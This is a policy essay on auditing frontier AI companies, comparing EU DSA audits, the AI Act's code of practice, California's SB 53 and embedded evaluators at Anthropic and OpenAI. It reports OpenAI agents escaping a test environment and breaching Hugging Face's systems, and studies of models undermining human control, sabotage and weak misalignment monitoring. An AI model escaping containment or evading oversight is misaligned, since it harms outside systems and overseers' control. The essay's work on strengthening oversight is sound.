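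None of these tests is certain to happen. The auditor only has to test compliance directly if it sees a reason to, and it will start from benchmarks that OpenAI wrote. Published research on chatbots' errors should give it plenty of reasons, though an auditor could decide that studies of other products or older models don't count.

### Requests for Google's data on AI answers

Researchers have already tried to use the DSA to study AI answers. In late October 2025, in the week the new rules on data access took effect, the German non-profit AlgorithmWatch asked for Google's internal data on AI Overviews. AlgorithmWatch's *Are Google AI Overviews killing media pluralism?* explains that the group wants to know how many people still visit websites after a search and how many stop at the summary, for which only Google has complete figures.

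AlgorithmWatch had first tested Google's AI Overviews from outside. Google said it wouldn't show Overviews for news or politics, but in September 2025 AlgorithmWatch easily got them for searches about the German government, and several contained the outdated claim that Olaf Scholz was chancellor. Such Overviews became rarer after AlgorithmWatch and other groups complained to the German regulator, but AlgorithmWatch couldn't tell whether the complaint had caused the change.

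Vermeulen and Lemoine write that AlgorithmWatch is already using vetted-researcher access for this work, but AlgorithmWatch's account describes only a request, which the German regulator had to assess. According to the European Commission, national regulators had received 49 applications under the new procedure by 19 May 2026, mostly for social media data. None had yet led to any data, a Commission official said in *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (Brandstätter, 2026).

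This is slow for research on AI products. AlgorithmWatch had sent an earlier request about chatbots and the European Parliament elections in February 2024, when the right to data was supposed to begin. The detailed rules came 20 months later, after the elections.

Complaints to regulators offer another way to get AI services examined. In April 2026 Italy's communications regulator, AGCOM, asked the Commission to assess AI Overviews and Google's AI Mode under the DSA after newspaper publishers complained (Reuters' *Italy’s media regulator asks EU to investigate Google AI search tools* (2026)). Unlike researchers, the Commission can demand Google's figures.

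ChatGPT's designation gives researchers the same rights against OpenAI from January 2027. The right to public data will probably be less useful for studying ChatGPT than for studying X, because posts on X are usually public and chats are private. Researchers will depend more on applying for internal data, such as how often ChatGPT searches before it answers a question about an election.

### The AI Act and American law

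The AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, covers models as well as products, but it has no equivalent of the DSA's yearly independent audit. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must test them, assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Like the DSA, the Act uses the term "systemic risk", but in the Act it means large-scale harm from a model's most advanced abilities.

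The DSA decides whom to cover by their number of users, whereas the AI Act goes by the amount of computation used in training. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ calculations to train it, even if hardly anyone uses it. Counting users works for harms that grow with the audience, such as election misinformation, but a model that can help someone break into computer systems may be dangerous even with very few users.

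A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how developers can meet their duties under the EU AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their models, except in cases such as when a model is at least as safe as one already assessed, or when the company has searched for a suitable evaluator and found none. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the code, and Meta refused.

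The developer chooses these evaluators, as platforms choose their auditors under the DSA. But the Commission can also evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to evaluate it, and can demand access to the model through a programming interface or to its source code. Under the AI Act's timetable, the Commission gained the power to enforce the duties on general-purpose models in August 2026. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

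*Addressing the Regulatory Gap* (Hartmann, Laranjeira de Pereira and colleagues, 2024) criticises the AI Act for giving researchers and civil society no right to data or models, although the DSA gives researchers some access to platforms. The code of practice has since narrowed this gap a little, because its signatories promise to give some outside evaluators free access to a model after its release. The developer still decides who qualifies, so this promise is weaker than a right that a regulator enforces.

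American law requires less. California's SB 53 makes developers of frontier models (the most capable ones) report "critical safety incidents", but it defines these narrowly, around death, injury and catastrophic risk. Goyal and colleagues note that some federal bills would, if passed, require audits of frontier AI companies. For now, most deep access for outsiders in the United States depends on private agreements.

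### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Two of these agreements date from autumn 2026. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had given "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help attackers or competitors. The company therefore wants outsiders to see the evidence and publish reasoned conclusions. Outside evaluators with this kind of access to an AI company are called embedded evaluators.

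Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices, on its equipment, and can use its internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can require some redactions but can't veto METR's conclusions. Anthropic also says that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they assess. Its other evaluators, including the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, have less access and more limited rights to publish.

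OpenAI followed on 16 November with four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out protocols on scope, disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. The assignments are short and specific. For example, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce has six weeks on site to examine how well OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception.

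Apollo has six people there for four months. They are studying whether models try to undermine human control over themselves or their successors, and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists four things they will examine:

- whether training rewards such behaviour
- whether tests can bring it out
- whether it happens when OpenAI's own staff use the models
- whether anyone could detect it in a model's reasoning

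OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee level" access in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees that it falls short, but praises the choice of assessors and points out that OpenAI did this voluntarily. A narrow assignment can still answer a narrow question well, but it gives assessors less chance to find a problem that nobody thought to put in the agreement.

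| | DSA audit | AI Act and its code | METR at Anthropic | Four assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses | The company | The developer; the Commission can appoint its own experts | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| Who pays | The company | The developer, for its own evaluations | No legal rule; METR raises its own funds | No legal rule; METR raises its own funds |
| Scope | Every duty in the DSA's third chapter | Serious risks from the most capable models | Risks from Anthropic's models and practices | Agreed topics, such as alignment and monitoring |
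| Access | Legal right to data, systems, staff and premises | Whatever the evaluation needs; the Commission can demand source code | Staff-like, under an agreement | Limited to each agreed scope |
| Publication | Within three months, with redactions; regulators get the full text | Summaries, where needed to assess or reduce risks | METR publishes; Anthropic can redact | Assessors publish; OpenAI can redact and ask for delays |
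| Consequences | Written response to each recommendation; Commission fines of up to 6% of turnover | Commission fines of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million | Publicity | Publicity |

The voluntary arrangements look better than the DSA in their choice of evaluators. METR, Apollo and Transluce specialise in how AI models behave, whereas the accountancy firms that carry out most DSA audits have tended to check procedures. But if a company keeps embedded evaluators waiting for documents, the evaluators can only complain publicly or leave.

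### What the evaluators have learned

METR had reviewed Anthropic's safety claims several times before it began working inside the company. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared redacted and unredacted drafts of its argument that two Claude models posed very little risk of sabotage. In the next round, METR (2026) reviewed two versions of a report on Claude Opus 4.6 and promised to update its review if changes to the public version affected its opinion. This promise protects readers from a company that shows the evaluator one document and publishes another.

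The most informative review was METR's, published on 20 October 2026. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (models pursuing aims their developers didn't intend). METR's best guess was that this was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do such harm, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. METR called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and it wasn't confident that its own methods would reveal a higher risk if there was one.

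METR saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public report, and they led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This is direct evidence that inside access can change an auditor's conclusion.

Deeper access can also produce findings that outsiders can't check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. METR listed the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss, and said that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. Another expert who saw that material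 might therefore have interpreted it differently.

Redactions had mattered less in a pilot earlier in the year, when METR assessed the risks from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions beyond what the report notes. The two assessments had different subjects, which may explain the contrast, but it would make sense for evaluators who see more secrets to have more of their evidence redacted.

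Under the DSA, regulators receive the complete, unredacted report. If that rule applied to Anthropic, a regulator could judge whether a redaction protects the public from a dangerous race between developers or mainly protects Anthropic's lead. METR's list of what it couldn't discuss is useful, but METR can't overrule Anthropic's decision.

Outsiders had much less access after OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment in 2026 and breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Goyal and colleagues report that the only outside investigation was done by three researchers, who worked at OpenAI's offices for six days. They could address only seven questions, agreed in advance, and couldn't query the main model involved. OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report.

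Three people working eight hours a day for six days have 144 hours in total. In the UK AI Security Institute's game, auditors spent 160 hours on five models and correctly classified only one. The tasks were different, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that six days is very little time to understand why an AI agent behaved as it did. Without the main model, the investigators also couldn't rerun the situation with small changes, which is the most direct way to find out what triggered the behaviour.

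The breach didn't trigger California's reporting duty either, because SB 53's definition concerns what a model does outside an evaluation, and this incident began inside one. The DSA's idea of a "misstatement" covers errors in a company's test environment, so a law that copied it would at least make that environment subject to audit.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the finished model just before release couldn't have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development. This argument supports access during training, which Apollo had an interest in promoting because it was preparing to become an embedded evaluator. Still, it is hard to dispute that testing a later version of a model can't show what an earlier version did.

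Investigators need their access to be settled before an incident. In July 2026, METR outlined the questions an incident investigation should answer and the access it might require. A law could make such a list a minimum requirement, so that the company under investigation wouldn't be negotiating the questions while also dealing with the publicity.

### Levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose a general system of frontier AI audits. Auditors would check a developer's claims about safety and security, and compare its practices with the law, its own policies and industry best practice. They would look at the whole company, including its computer security, its decision-making and the models that only its staff use. Several of the contributors work for METR, Apollo or Transluce, which would be natural candidates to do such audits.

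A DSA auditor must always reach "reasonable assurance". Brundage and colleagues propose instead that auditors state which of four levels of assurance each audit provides. The first level matches the best current practice, and they recommend it as a minimum for frontier AI. They want the leading developers to reach the second soon. At that level, auditors see more non-public information, rely less on what the company tells them and assess more of the company. Nobody can yet provide the third or fourth level. At the fourth, an auditor would be able to rule out any significant deception by the company.

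Labels like these would make audits easier to compare. In its October review, for example, METR agreed that the risk was low but had little confidence in the evidence, and a headline could easily mention only the low risk. The level would show how thoroughly the auditor had checked. But companies might advertise it as a safety rating, even though first-level audits of a safe model and a dangerous one would carry the same label.

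Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to list the conditions on which each finding depends, such as the model version and the safeguards in use, so that the finding lapses automatically when one of them changes. Software could monitor the fast-changing parts of the system between full audits. This approach improves on the DSA's yearly reports, which can be out of date when they appear. Automatic expiry would need a threshold, because a company that updates its chatbot every week can't pay for a new audit each time. An auditor could rerun a fixed set of prompts after every update and reopen the audit only if the answers changed by more than an agreed amount.

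### Keeping auditors independent

The DSA bans auditors from selling other services to a company they audit and from charging fees that depend on the result. Both bans would carry over to AI companies with few changes. AI evaluators need further limits, because people often move between a small number of laboratories and the organisations that assess them. Brundage and colleagues want waiting periods for moves in either direction. OpenAI's protocols already cover conflict disclosures and "cool off" periods.

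The rule that lets a company choose its own auditor is a poor one to copy. X hired another firm after a critical first audit. Hartmann and colleagues would call a statutory auditor "second-party" because it works under contract for the company it assesses. They warn of "audit washing", in which auditors cater to their clients' interests. Brundage and colleagues want standard contract terms that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor. They also want an oversight body that can withdraw auditors' accreditation, modelled on the one that supervises the auditors of American public companies.

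A regulator could also assign auditors at random from an accredited list, though there may be too few qualified organisations for this now. METR already works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so a random draw might often pick a group that knows the company well, which would bring expertise at the expense of independence.

The EU's audit rules bar companies from interfering with the auditor's methods. A similar rule would be valuable in AI, because an assessor limited to seven agreed questions can be honest and still miss the most important fact. The rule wouldn't be enough on its own, since DSA auditors also rely on the company's own benchmarks. Brundage and colleagues would let auditors define their own measures.

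Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, has said that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access. The DSA's requirement to justify each sample and describe the planned methods would help make tests repeatable. An embedded evaluator could easily publish the number of prompts, the model versions and the grading rules, even where the answers have to stay secret.

### Rights for people outside the company

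Embedded evaluators can't replace independent outsiders. Goyal and colleagues describe a choice between a few evaluators with deep access and many auditors who are more independent but see less. The law can support both groups. Outsiders mainly need protection from bans and lawsuits, plus some data they can't collect themselves.

Outside testers need protection even more when they audit chatbots than when they audit feeds. To find out whether a chatbot helps people make weapons, a tester has to send the kind of prompts a criminal would. The company may close the tester's account, and it could sue for breach of its terms. Brundage and colleagues propose a "safe harbour", a legal promise to leave good-faith testers alone if they follow established practices. The EU's code of practice contains a version of this, in which signatories agree not to take legal action against outside evaluators who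 don't misuse personal data or endanger the public, and who follow a reasonable policy on disclosing what they find.

Companies can fairly object that an attacker could claim to be a researcher. Requiring researchers to register in advance and to report dangerous findings to the company before publishing them would reduce that problem. The wait before publication needs a limit, or a company could delay a damaging result until after a product launch.

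Hartmann and colleagues want the AI Act to give researchers and civil society access to data and models, at least for high-risk systems such as software that helps decide who gets a job or a benefit. They would also extend the DSA's access rights to journalists and more non-profit groups. The DSA's system of vetted researchers looks like a reasonable template for chatbots, though privacy is the main difficulty. Counts by topic, supplied by the company, would be enough to study how often people ask for medical advice, but judging how good the advice was would require reading some real conversations, perhaps on the company's own computers and with names removed.

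The first year of vetted access suggests that researchers need more than a legal right to data. If the rules for AI had the same 20-month delay and then produced no data for more than six months, the models would often be out of use before the research began. A deadline for each stage would help, and so would a standard dataset that every approved researcher could get without a separate negotiation.

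### Trade secrets, security and cost

Companies have some reason to fear for their trade secrets. Goyal and colleagues cite research showing that even ordinary use through a programming interface can reveal a model's characteristics and training data, or help a competitor imitate it. But paying customers already have that access, so the risk is a weak reason to refuse it to auditors. The objection is stronger for training methods, which customers never see. Brundage and colleagues would let only a few members of the audit team read such material on site. They also suggest that an AI system could summarise documents too sensitive to share. The auditor would then have to test the summaries, especially if the company's own model wrote them.

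Auditors can also be targets for theft. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and in the other they systematically probed its public-facing systems. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive. These incidents are a reason to keep evidence inside the developer's offices, as Anthropic and OpenAI do, and to test an auditor's own security as part of accreditation.

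Cost is a more serious objection to audits for small developers than for large ones. The DSA avoids this problem by requiring audits only of very large services. For AI, a threshold based only on the number of users would miss a powerful model that a company uses only internally, so a law would need to consider capability too.

Evaluators also need funders who don't control them. METR said in August 2026 that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months, for work that includes risk assessments and incident investigations. This funding gives it some freedom from the companies it assesses, but a system that many countries rely on shouldn't depend on one organisation's fundraising.

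A levy could replace both donations and direct fees. The Commission already charges very large services up to 0.05% of their worldwide net income for its supervision. An AI developer that spends all its revenue on computing would have no net income and pay nothing under that formula, so revenue would be a better base. At the same rate, a company with $20 billion in revenue would pay $10 million a year. If an evaluator costs $500,000 a year, including equipment and support, that would fund 20 evaluators, more than three times as many people as METR has inside Anthropic.
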